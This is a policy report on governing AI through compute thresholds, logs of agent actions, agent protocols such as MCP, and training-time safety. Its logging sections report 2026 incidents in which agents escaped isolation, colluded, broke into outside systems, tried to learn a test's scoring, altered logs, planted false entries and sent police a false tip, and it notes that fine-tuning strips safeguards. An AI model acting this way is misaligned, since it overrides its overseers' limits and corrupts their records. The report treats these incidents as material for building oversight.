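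| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revoked |

A model above the EU's threshold is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", so its developer must test it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15m (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The heaviest duties in California and New York fall on developers that also have annual revenues above $500m. California's definition includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so it covers some of the newer methods (text published by Counsel Stack).

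None of these rules counts the compute a model uses to answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that this has become a serious omission because a model can now get better results by reasoning for longer or by trying many answers and choosing the best. In the paper's illustration, an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that uses these methods. The second model would be far below every threshold in the table.

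The thresholds were meant to pick out the most advanced models, but they now also include older and weaker ones. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. If that continued from late 2023 to late 2026, the largest training runs grew 64-fold while the EU's threshold stayed the same.

It isn't obvious whether to raise or lower a compute threshold over time. Erben and colleagues note that better training methods are a reason to lower it, because the same abilities need less compute each year. A regulator's limited staff is a reason to raise it. They think a threshold works best for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommended raising the EU's to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They also describe the option of tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for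 example at a tenth of its compute.

Regulators have been slow to respond. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher EU threshold in 2025, partly to spare their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. Ansari still listed the threshold as 10²⁵ in September.

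California made its threshold harder to change. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators replaced this power with a yearly report to the legislature recommending changes, so every correction now needs a new law.

The damage so far is probably modest. The Commission can apply the stricter duties to a dangerous model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The thresholds have also helped by giving developers a legal reason to estimate their compute before starting a large run. But they show the risk of writing today's idea of what makes a model powerful into a rule that is hard to change.

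### What to fix now and what to leave open

The thresholds went out of date because they rest on a judgment about which compute matters. A record that a certain chip ran a certain job for six hours doesn't depend on that judgment, so it stays true whatever researchers discover next. If a future law counts the compute used to generate answers, a company with good records can calculate the new total for past years too.

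Developers and data centers should therefore start keeping raw records now. For each job, they should record the type and number of chips, the start and end times, the speed achieved, the numerical precision, and who ordered the work. For training, they should also record the number of tokens, the source of the data, and any earlier model whose weights or answers the developer used. They should include abandoned runs, since a later rule may count them.

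Keeping these records takes little storage. If a data center saved 100 bytes about each of 10,000 chips every minute, a year of records would fill about half a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary disk. Staff time to set up the system and label the jobs would cost more. Security is the larger worry, because detailed records could reveal how a company trains its models. Casper and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of strict accounting.

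A company can reduce that risk by keeping the records itself and sending a regulator only a cryptographic fingerprint of each month's file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The regulator can't learn the contents from the fingerprint, but an inspector can use it years later to confirm that the company has not rewritten the records. A fingerprint can't reveal changes made before it was created, so the company should start fingerprinting when it starts keeping records.

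A few shared conventions are also worth agreeing on early, such as units, time stamps and names for the main kinds of job, with room for new ones. Regulators should put the definition of a model's total computing power, the treatment of teacher models and the thresholds in rules they can change without a new statute, and set dates for reviewing them. If they later decide that the distillation loophole matters, they can close it for existing models too, provided someone recorded what the teacher model did.

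## Logs of what AI agents do

A ledger of chip-hours can show how much computing power a company's agents used, but not what they did with it. Investigators need logs for that, which are records that software writes automatically as it works. An AI agent can send emails, fill in forms or run programs on someone else's computer, and afterwards its log may be the only evidence of which agent acted and why.

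In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered, often months late, that their agents had entered other organizations' systems. The logs were good enough to establish most of what had happened, but nobody had read the relevant parts in time.

### What a useful entry holds

An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software such as a search engine or a database. A useful log records every call. Suppose a travel company's agent asks a second agent to book one hotel room, and the hotel receives two bookings. The table shows what the log should contain.

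| Field | Example | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | March 14, 2026, 09:21:07.412 UTC | Putting the actions of several agents in order |
| Model version | The exact version and its settings | Repeating the task, or finding others the same version did |
| Instruction | "Book one room for May 2", and who asked | Telling a user's mistake from an agent's |
| Tool call | The full request to the hotel's website | Seeing what the agent did |
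| Permission | The account it used and the spending limit a manager approved | Judging whether it exceeded its authority |
| Result | "Booking confirmed", with a reference number | Seeing which attempts succeeded |
| Links | The agent that delegated the task, and their messages | Following the task from one agent to the next |

According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, logs today typically record inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that this is not enough when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from someone skipping a check they were supposed to make. The permission and link fields cover part of that gap. They would show that a manager approved the booking, but not whether the manager read it first.

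### What the logs of 2026 revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days in all. They used about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

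METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators followed how the attack developed by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face's own logs might have shown the break-in, but not its purpose.

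The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated these times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing small parts, and METR estimated that it had slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on their main message board.

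The investigators couldn't query the main model in the incident because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it afterward. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved and to interview staff. A log that names the model version is more useful if someone can still run that version.

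OpenAI also lost some evidence by accident. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using an unauthorized message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of this discovery. Engineers then rebuilt the affected system, which erased the board, and the agents soon set up another. A copy made before the rebuild would have kept the first board's messages in one place.

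The Medicare case shows that a company can find an incident in its logs and still report it late. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, about eight weeks later, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It did not email the agency until September 10, another four weeks later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws this timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

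Services Australia then took a day and a half to notice the email, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI later explained that it had wanted to give a complete account, and conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The logs were also useful to the victim, because they let OpenAI report, with evidence, that it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

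Anthropic had trouble finding the relevant transcripts. In July it searched about 141,000 of them and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real systems during security tests. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search that followed. Software scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found no new case of similar or worse severity.

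Another review, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covered less serious behavior, such as submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 used a police website on July 18 to offer the Philadelphia police information about an unsolved murder. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, more than 11 weeks later. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Because both sides had kept records, the police could confirm that the tip had not misled any detectives. If agents had a reliable way to identify themselves, the police might have learned of the tip sooner.

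Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI also took months to discover and disclose two incidents it rated "critical". All these cases came to light because records existed. A company that kept no logs would have found nothing, so the published cases are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave elsewhere.

### Making tampering visible

Anyone who wants to hide an action has a reason to change the log, and in July some of the agents tried. As with compute records, cryptographic fingerprints can make later changes visible. Engineers give each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the previous entry's:

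Fₙ = H(Fₙ₋₁, Eₙ)

Eₙ is the nth entry, Fₙ is its fingerprint, and H is the function that calculates it. To hide a change to entry 500 of 1,000, a tamperer has to recalculate fingerprints 500 to 1,000, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The chain is therefore weak protection by itself, but it becomes strong if the company sends the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every few minutes, because the tamperer can't change the auditor's copy.

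TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, a page by a seller of logging software, also lists digital signatures and Merkle roots. A Merkle root is a single fingerprint for a whole batch of entries. A computer calculates it by combining the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until only one is left. A company can show an inspector one entry from a batch of a million and prove with about 20 fingerprints that it belongs to the batch, without showing the other entries.

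These methods can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. METR found that agents had planted false entries in over 7 percent of the transcripts it reviewed. The false entries were small experiments and easy to spot, but a chain of fingerprints would have preserved them along with the true ones. It is safer to have separate software, which the agent cannot alter, record each call as it passes. Investigators can then compare that record with the one kept by the service that received the call.

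### What a year of logs would cost

Suppose a company's agents do 100,000 tasks a day with 50 tool calls each, and the company keeps every record for a year. An entry with the fields in the table takes up 2 kilobytes. A full transcript, including the web pages and files that the agent opened, takes up 6 megabytes per task. Storage costs $20 per terabyte a month. An AI monitor charges $2 per million tokens, and there are 200,000 tokens to read per task. The company also has 20 older systems, each of which logs in its own format and would take an engineer eight weeks to convert, at $5,000 a week. (All these figures are assumptions.)

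| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the basic entries | 3.65 terabytes | $900 a year |
| Storing full transcripts | 219 terabytes | $53,000 a year |
| Having AI read the most suspicious 2 percent | 146 billion tokens | $292,000 a year |
| Privacy and security work | Two specialists at $250,000 | $500,000 a year |
| Converting old formats | 20 systems | $800,000 once |

In this example, incompatible formats cost the most in the first year, and privacy costs the most afterwards. Storage would still cost the least at five times the price. Having AI read all the logs would cost $14.6m a year, so the company needs a cheap way to choose the 2 percent it should read. Anthropic's first scan flagged about the same share. Consistent fields make the logs much easier to search for this purpose.

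OpenAI's experience also suggests that reviewing logs costs more than storing them. The company has 50 petabytes of records to review, and the review costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). Storing the records at $20 per terabyte a month would cost about $33,000 a day, a fifteenth as much.

### Two costs of starting late

A company that starts logging late can't go back and create the records it missed. In the example, nobody can reconstruct the three million tasks from each month without logs. The company can't know in advance which of those tasks will matter, though most never will.

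Agreeing late on a common format has a different cost, which grows with the number of systems. Suppose the company adds two systems a month, and that designing a new system to use the common format costs $5,000 while converting it later costs $40,000. Waiting a year then adds 24 × $35,000, or $840,000. But AI may make conversion much cheaper, because a computer can largely check whether data has been converted correctly. If conversion cost a tenth as much, converting all 24 systems later would cost $96,000, less than the $120,000 needed to design them for the common format from the start.

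The company can therefore postpone the common format at moderate risk, but not the recording. Better AI can rearrange the fields in an old log, but it can't recover a permission that nobody wrote down. Sometimes it can infer a missing field from other evidence, as METR's investigators did with the times, though their results were only approximate.

### The European rules and their postponement

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* gives three purposes for the records: to identify risks and substantial changes, to let the provider monitor the system after selling it, and to let the deployer monitor it in use. (The provider is the company that develops the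 system, and the deployer is the organization that uses it.)

Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Other laws, particularly on personal data, can set a different period.

The Act sets a minimum list of what to record only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* lists the four items: the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide, applies nearly the same minimum to every high-risk system. A company that followed this guide for a hiring agent could record the name of a database and leave out the agent's tool calls.

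Many agents fall outside these rules. An agent that books travel or writes code is usually not high-risk, and the Act exempts research and testing before release unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Article 12 would therefore probably not have covered most of the incidents of 2026, which happened during the companies' own training and testing.

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines* notes that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, took effect on July 27. The law moved the August 2 start date to December 2, 2027. High-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates have until August 2, 2028.

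The postponement also widens an exemption. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the Omnibus clarifies which systems qualify. Under the wording the Commission proposed in November 2025, one unit sold before the cutoff exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same.

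Suppose 1,000 designs are on the market in August 2026 and companies add 50 a month. Delaying the cutoff by 16 months raises the number of exempt designs to 1,800, and delaying it another year raises it to 2,400. The number of exempt copies can keep growing after the cutoff, because companies may go on selling the old designs. Companies also have a reason to release products just before the cutoff and to avoid large changes afterwards.

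The exemption may matter less for agents than for other products, since developers update agents often and a major update could end it. The 2024 Act also requires systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030, even if their designs haven't changed. Many exempt systems will keep some logs because engineers need them to find faults.

### Standards that are still drafts

Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says lawmakers wanted companies to have standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. That is reasonable, since a company that designed its logs by guesswork in 2026 might have had to convert them in 2027. But lawmakers could have required companies to start recording basic facts immediately and set the format later.

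ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard that describes what logging systems should be able to do and offers a model for organizing the information. EN 18229-1 is its European counterpart, and once the Commission has formally accepted it, companies that follow it should be able to presume that they meet Article 12. Neither standard was finished in June, when Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and EN 18229-1 was open for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft.

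Under the European draft, companies would choose which events to record based on their own risk management, according to VDE, a German engineering association. Two companies could therefore both comply but keep quite different logs. The standards may make converting logs easier, but they probably won't make it unnecessary.

### How long to keep them

The Act's six-month retention period would have been too short for one of the 2026 incidents. Anthropic found the January case in August, and a company that deleted its transcripts after six months would have lost the evidence by then.

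Keeping all logs for years would create privacy problems. A transcript can contain a customer's medical questions or show how an employee spends the day, and European law forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A company can reduce these problems by keeping the basic entries longer than the full transcripts. In the earlier example, storing five years of basic entries would cost about $4,400 a year, and the company could delete most transcripts after one year.

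The company can delete personal data without breaking the chain of fingerprints. It can encrypt each person's data with a separate key and calculate the fingerprints from the encrypted version. When it destroys the key, nobody can read the data, but the fingerprints still match. Basic entries can contain names, so they also need limits on who may read them.

Some AI companies promise certain business customers not to retain any of their data. In those cases the customer has to keep the log, because Article 19 covers only logs a provider controls.

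### Secrets, theft and unread logs

Transcripts can reveal how a company trains and tests its models, so companies have a reason to keep outsiders from reading them. METR and OpenAI reached a workable compromise. METR's investigators read unredacted transcripts at OpenAI's offices, while OpenAI limited how many passages of raw reasoning they could publish and removed some figures. But OpenAI had invited them and set the scope, and METR admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from cooperating affected some of its decisions about the report. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to hold back.

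A large log is also a target for theft because it may hold passwords, customers' files and detailed information about a company's internal systems. The company can't recall a stolen copy. To lower the risk, software can remove passwords before it writes an entry, and the company can store the log on a separate system where agents can add entries but not read or change them. Some risk remains, which is another reason to delete full transcripts once they are unlikely to be needed.

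The 2026 incidents give more support to the objection that nobody will read the logs. AI can do most of the reading, but not yet reliably. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI credits, roughly $300 per transcript. Their AI agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

Companies can catch some problems as they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors agents for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. The program catches only the kinds of behavior its designers thought to look for. Stored logs can also help with the kinds they missed, because staff can search the logs again once they know what to look for or have a better model to read them.

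## Shared protocols and identities for AI agents

A company can improve its own agents' logs on its own, but before another company's agents can identify their owner to it, the two companies have to agree where that information goes in a message and how to check it. Such agreements are part of a protocol, and they become harder to change as more organizations build on them.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the best case to study. Anthropic released it in November 2024 without security requirements for servers on the internet. Thousands of developers adopted it, and its maintainers have been adding such requirements since.

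### One request, step by step

MCP connects agents to outside tools and data. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the software involved. The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat assistant, and contains a client that exchanges messages with a server. The server is a separate program, often run by another company, that offers tools.

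Suppose a user asks her assistant to find pictures of otters in her company's online photo library.

1. The client opens a login page in the user's browser. She logs in and agrees to let the assistant search the library.
2. The login service sends the client a one-time code, which the client exchanges for a token, a string of characters that works as a pass. The client must also present a secret that it made up before the login began, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
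3. The client asks the server which tools it offers, and the host gives the list to the AI model.
4. The model chooses the search tool. The client sends the server a message containing the protocol version, the tool's name, the word "otters", the assistant's name and the token.
5. The server checks the token and returns the pictures. If it needs something more, such as confirmation of a payment, it asks for that instead, and the client repeats the request with the user's answer.

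The otter search comes from a sample message that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published with its July 2026 version. The server can use the token to identify whose account is in use. But the assistant's name is whatever its programmer typed ("my-app" in the sample), and no field identifies the running copy of the assistant or the person or company responsible for it.

Another protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), lets agents give work to one another. Each agent publishes an agent card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. If a user wants a poster printed, her assistant can read the card of a printing company's agent and send it the job. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), engineers had to write separate code for each pair of systems before A2A.

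### Who runs the protocols and who uses them

MCP and A2A each began at a single company and now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the nonprofit Linux Foundation hosts. Anthropic donated MCP in late 2025. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, and IBM merged a competing protocol into A2A in August 2025. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026.

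MCP's main software kits get nearly half a billion downloads a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that downloads have quadrupled this year. Downloads greatly outnumber users because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues confirmed 7,973 MCP servers on the public internet, while *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes more than 21,000 as detectable. Neither count includes servers inside company networks.

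More than 150 organizations support A2A, though support can mean anything from a public endorsement to daily use. Huawei uses it to connect its phones' built-in assistant to agents in other companies' apps. Google and PayPal are building a payment system on top of it.

### How MCP acquired its security

According to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, users at first downloaded MCP servers and ran them on their own computers, so leaving out logins was reasonable. Leaving them out became dangerous once companies put servers on the internet, where strangers could reach them. The maintainers added a login framework within five months and have revised it three times since. The framework is based on OAuth, an established standard that lets a user give one program limited access to her account on another without sharing her password.

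| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No security requirements for servers on the internet |
| March 2025 | An OAuth framework, with automatic registration of new clients recommended |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server each token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain tokens meant for another |
| November 2025 | Servers can ask for permissions one step at a time, and a published description of the client becomes the preferred form of registration |
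| July 2026 | Clients must check which login service answered them and may not reuse credentials with another, and automatic registration is due for removal |

No version of the Model Context Protocol up to November 2025 required every server to have a login. Its *Authorization* (2025), part of the November version, still calls authorization optional.

More than a year after OAuth arrived, Zhou and colleagues reported that 41 percent of the 7,973 servers had no authentication, 29 percent used fixed keys or tokens, and 30 percent used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was connected to a company's customer database and let anyone read more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

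The researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, most often in automatic registration. This result probably makes OAuth servers look worse than they are, because the researchers could not test 316 other OAuth servers that had strict company access controls.

Developers more likely left the servers open because OAuth was optional and took a lot of work to set up than because MCP adopted it late. *Exposed by Design* found that 41.6 percent of the servers it had confirmed disappeared within three days. With so much turnover, developers probably built many of the open servers after March 2025, when they could have used OAuth.

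Measurements of hosted servers support this. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) examined 179 addresses from two public registries and found that 94.6 percent of the servers on commercial hosting platforms required OAuth. *Exposed by Design* searched far more widely and found that 91.8 percent of the 414 servers it tested lacked OAuth. The samples are too different for a precise comparison, but servers seem much more likely to have a login when the hosting company supplies it.

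### What the changes cost

Nobody seems to have published a total. The project reports that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization. It also acknowledges that the July 2026 version will mean extra work for some of them, especially if their software relied on sessions, a way of linking messages that the new version removed.

Automatic registration shows how these costs arise. The maintainers recommended it in March 2025 so that any client could connect to any server without a person setting it up, and they deprecated it 16 months later. By then, developers had built it into many servers, and Zhou and colleagues found 1,118 that offered it. If moving each server to the replacement took an engineer three days at $1,000 a day (both figures are guesses), the work would cost about $3.4m. That is far less than replacing chips would cost, but hundreds of separate teams have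 to do the work because the maintainers can't do it for them.

### What researchers want built in

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that training agents to behave well is not enough, just as road safety depends on traffic lights as well as driving lessons. It proposes systems outside the agents that would make their actions easier to trace, limit and correct.

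Identity binding means verifying who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent, as a license plate links a car to its owner. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for a legal claim. Each running copy of an agent would also have its own ID, because two copies of the same model can have different users and do different things. If an agent split a harmful job among sub-agents, their IDs could connect them to the agent that created them.

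Permissions should be narrow and easy to cancel. Suppose a user gives a travel agent a budget of $2,000, and the agent starts a sub-agent to find a hotel. The sub-agent should be able to spend, say, $300, only on hotels and only until Friday, and its permission should end if the user cancels the first agent's. MCP has no standard way to do this yet. Existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens, according to the roadmap that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project updated in November. The maintainers plan to let an agent prove that it holds a private key when it uses a token, so that a stolen token would be useless without the key.

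People also need ways to stop an agent or undo what it did. Chan and colleagues describe oversight layers, which detect a risky action and let a person or a trusted program reject it. MCP's July 2026 version makes one form of this easier by letting a server ask for confirmation before it deletes data or spends money. Undoing an action is harder. Banks can reverse a fraudulent payment, but some actions, such as telling a stranger a secret, can't be undone. Easy reversals could also make users careless and make it hard for merchants to plan, since agents' orders might be canceled at any time. Chan and colleagues suggest charging for the ability to reverse actions, as insurers charge for coverage.

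Finally, people need somewhere to report what other people's agents have done. A company may never learn that its agent's messages corrupted another company's agent. In 2025, Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting systems took reports only from people, and that no mechanism committed governments or companies to respond. A new system would have to filter out false reports, which agents can write convincingly in large numbers. It would also need someone on duty, as Services Australia's slow reaction to OpenAI's email showed.

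### Who is writing the identity standards

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026, according to *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (National Law Review, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity center also asked for comments on a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence what buyers and supervisors expect. NIST's work on design principles is recent. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a series on the subject on October 27.

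In August, intelligence official Doug Cossa said that US government agencies had no unified way to establish an AI agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). Industry groups working on parts of the problem include GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for logging in without passwords (McConvey, *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector*, 2026).

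MCP's maintainers are forming a working group on agent identity and plan to cooperate with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. They have moved the next MCP release from December 2026 to March 30, 2027, and have not firmly committed to its contents. With so many groups at work, agents could end up with several incompatible identity systems.

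### Why the number of users matters

The features that researchers want differ in how much they depend on other organizations.

| Feature | Useful if one company adopts it alone? |
|---|---|
| Approval before a risky action | Yes |
| Undoing actions in its own systems | Yes |
| Narrow, short-lived permissions | Yes, for access to its own services |
| Incident reports | Partly, because the most useful reports come from outsiders |
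| Agent IDs and verified owners | Only where other parties recognize them |

A company can add the features near the top of the table at any time, at a cost that depends mainly on its own systems. For those near the bottom, it has to wait for other organizations, even if the software is free.

Suppose an online shop earns $1m a month from honest customers' agents and loses $50,000 a month to fraud by agents it can't identify. Turning away every unidentified agent would prevent the fraud, but the shop would also lose the honest customers whose agents have no verified identity. It would come out ahead only if those customers brought in less than 5 percent of the $1m. Until then, the shop accepts unidentified agents, and developers have little reason to give their agents verified identities that no shop requires.

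The shop can avoid this deadlock by first requiring identities where the risk is concentrated. Suppose orders above $1,000 account for half of the fraud but only 2 percent of honest earnings. Requiring an identity for those orders would save $25,000 a month and cost at most $20,000, even if no customer's agent had an identity yet. Developers would then have a reason to add identities to their agents. Signed internet routes spread gradually in a similar way.

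### Can quick updates and gateways solve the problem?

Software companies can change protocols much faster than they can replace equipment. Hosting companies and makers of software kits announced support for MCP's July 2026 version within days, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*. But developers can take much longer to start using a new version. In March 2025, MCP replaced its method of sending messages over the internet. About six months later, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found only 27.9 percent adoption of the new method. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) reported that the June 2025 version was more widely implemented than the November 2025 version that followed it.

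A gateway program can often spare developers the work by checking, blocking or translating messages between agents and servers. The July 2026 version of MCP puts the name of the requested tool in a header, the outer part of the message, so a gateway can block a forbidden tool without reading the rest. A company can also put a login in front of an old server without changing the server itself.

If 10,000 servers each need a change that costs $2,000, the total is $20m. If 8,500 of them are behind five gateways that cost $200,000 each to update, the total falls to $4m. Such concentration is realistic for some groups of servers. In the sample of 179 addresses, one company, Cloudflare, hosted 85.5 percent of the servers that the researchers could reach. But a fault at that company could affect most of those servers at once.

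Gateways handle differences in format well, but they help much less when the information was never recorded. A gateway can move an agent's ID from one field to another, but it can't recover which manager approved a sub-agent or how much that manager allowed it to spend. It also can't make a bank trust another company's method of checking identities. Message formats are therefore easier to standardize late than identities and chains of permission, which every organization along the way has to record and pass on.

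### The case against settling early

MCP's maintainers have often changed their minds. In March 2025 they added a way to send several requests in one batch, and in June they removed it. They later abolished sessions and began to retire automatic registration. If a government had written the March 2025 version into law, companies might still have to support all three features. The login system is also designed for a person sitting at a browser, but many agents now work in the cloud while their users are away. Chan and colleagues accept that some infrastructure can wait. For example, tools that hold agents to complex agreements are of little use until agents can negotiate them.

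An early standard can also favor the company that wrote it. Chan and colleagues warn that a dominant developer could build an identity system that ignores its competitors' IDs, much as a restaurant can't move its Yelp profile to Google. A company that depends on advertising might prefer a protocol that makes it hard for agents to block ads. Moving MCP and A2A to a foundation makes such favoritism less likely because competitors now share the work, but it doesn't give every user a vote. For example, under Model Context Protocol's *Governance Succession and Amendment*, the remaining lead maintainers choose the successor when one of them leaves.

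Identity rules may do more lasting harm. If every agent had to reveal its owner, a worker might be afraid to use one to report an employer's crimes, and a leaked register could show criminals whose agents control large accounts. An agent could instead prove only that some verified person is responsible for it, which would be enough for many services. Someone would still have to store the names securely, so Chan and colleagues conclude that identity binding won't suit every use of agents. A reasonable compromise is to require it for large payments or access to medical records, but not for reading public web pages.

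Another risk of certificates of good behavior is that people trust them too much. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them, and one study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it. It would be better to delay such certificates for agents until someone can test their claims.

### Leaving room for later changes

Maintainers can lower these risks by deciding early how the protocol will change and leaving many of the details until later. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog for July 2026 includes several ways to do this.

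Every request now carries a version number. If a client using a future 2027 version contacts a server that supports only the 2026 version, the server returns a standard error. The client can then query the server for its supported versions and resend the request in one they share, so the server's owner doesn't have to upgrade on the same day as everyone else. A2A has had version negotiation since its first stable release in March 2026.

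MCP messages also have a place for extra information, and each side can list the optional extensions it supports. The maintainers have reserved a block of error numbers for future versions so developers don't use them for something else. An identity scheme could therefore begin as an extension that a few companies test. The maintainers could then add it to the main protocol if it worked, or drop it without breaking everyone's software if it didn't.

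The maintainers now also promise at least 12 months' notice before they remove a feature. Previously, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, breaking changes could arrive without warning. But a long notice period may let servers keep accepting a weak method for another year. The maintainers may need a faster procedure for serious security flaws.

Spare fields in a protocol's messages are useful only if the software at both ends can act on what they contain, as the slow spread of IPv6 showed. Before the standards are final, a company can prepare by giving each of its agents an ID, recording who is responsible for each agent, and replacing permanent keys with tokens that expire. It can convert to the standard format later.

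Even a perfect protocol won't identify agents that don't use it. In January 2025, Chan and colleagues suggested that online services give agents a separate channel, where operators could require IDs or shut off access during an attack without shutting out people. They warned that this might be urgent, because agents would have less reason to use the channel once they could handle websites made for people. Many agents now can, and the agent that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip did so through a public website. Services can still attract agents to a separate channel by making it faster or allowing more requests, but the incentive has to be larger than it would have been two years ago.

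## Safety choices made while a model is trained

Once a model has been trained, its developer can't change the data it was pretrained on. The developer can only train the model further or start again with a new one. A safety measure that belongs in pretraining therefore has an early deadline, and a planner needs to know whether meeting it makes the model cheaper to protect or the protection harder to remove.

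Most safety training now comes after pretraining. The developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as dangerous requests followed by refusals. This is quick, and the developer can repeat it whenever a new problem appears. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training (small adjustments of the weights), or fewer, have consistently undone existing safeguards of this kind. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds that even fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken them, because safety training that comes only at the end may change a model's behavior while leaving its underlying abilities almost intact.

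### Is an earlier start better?

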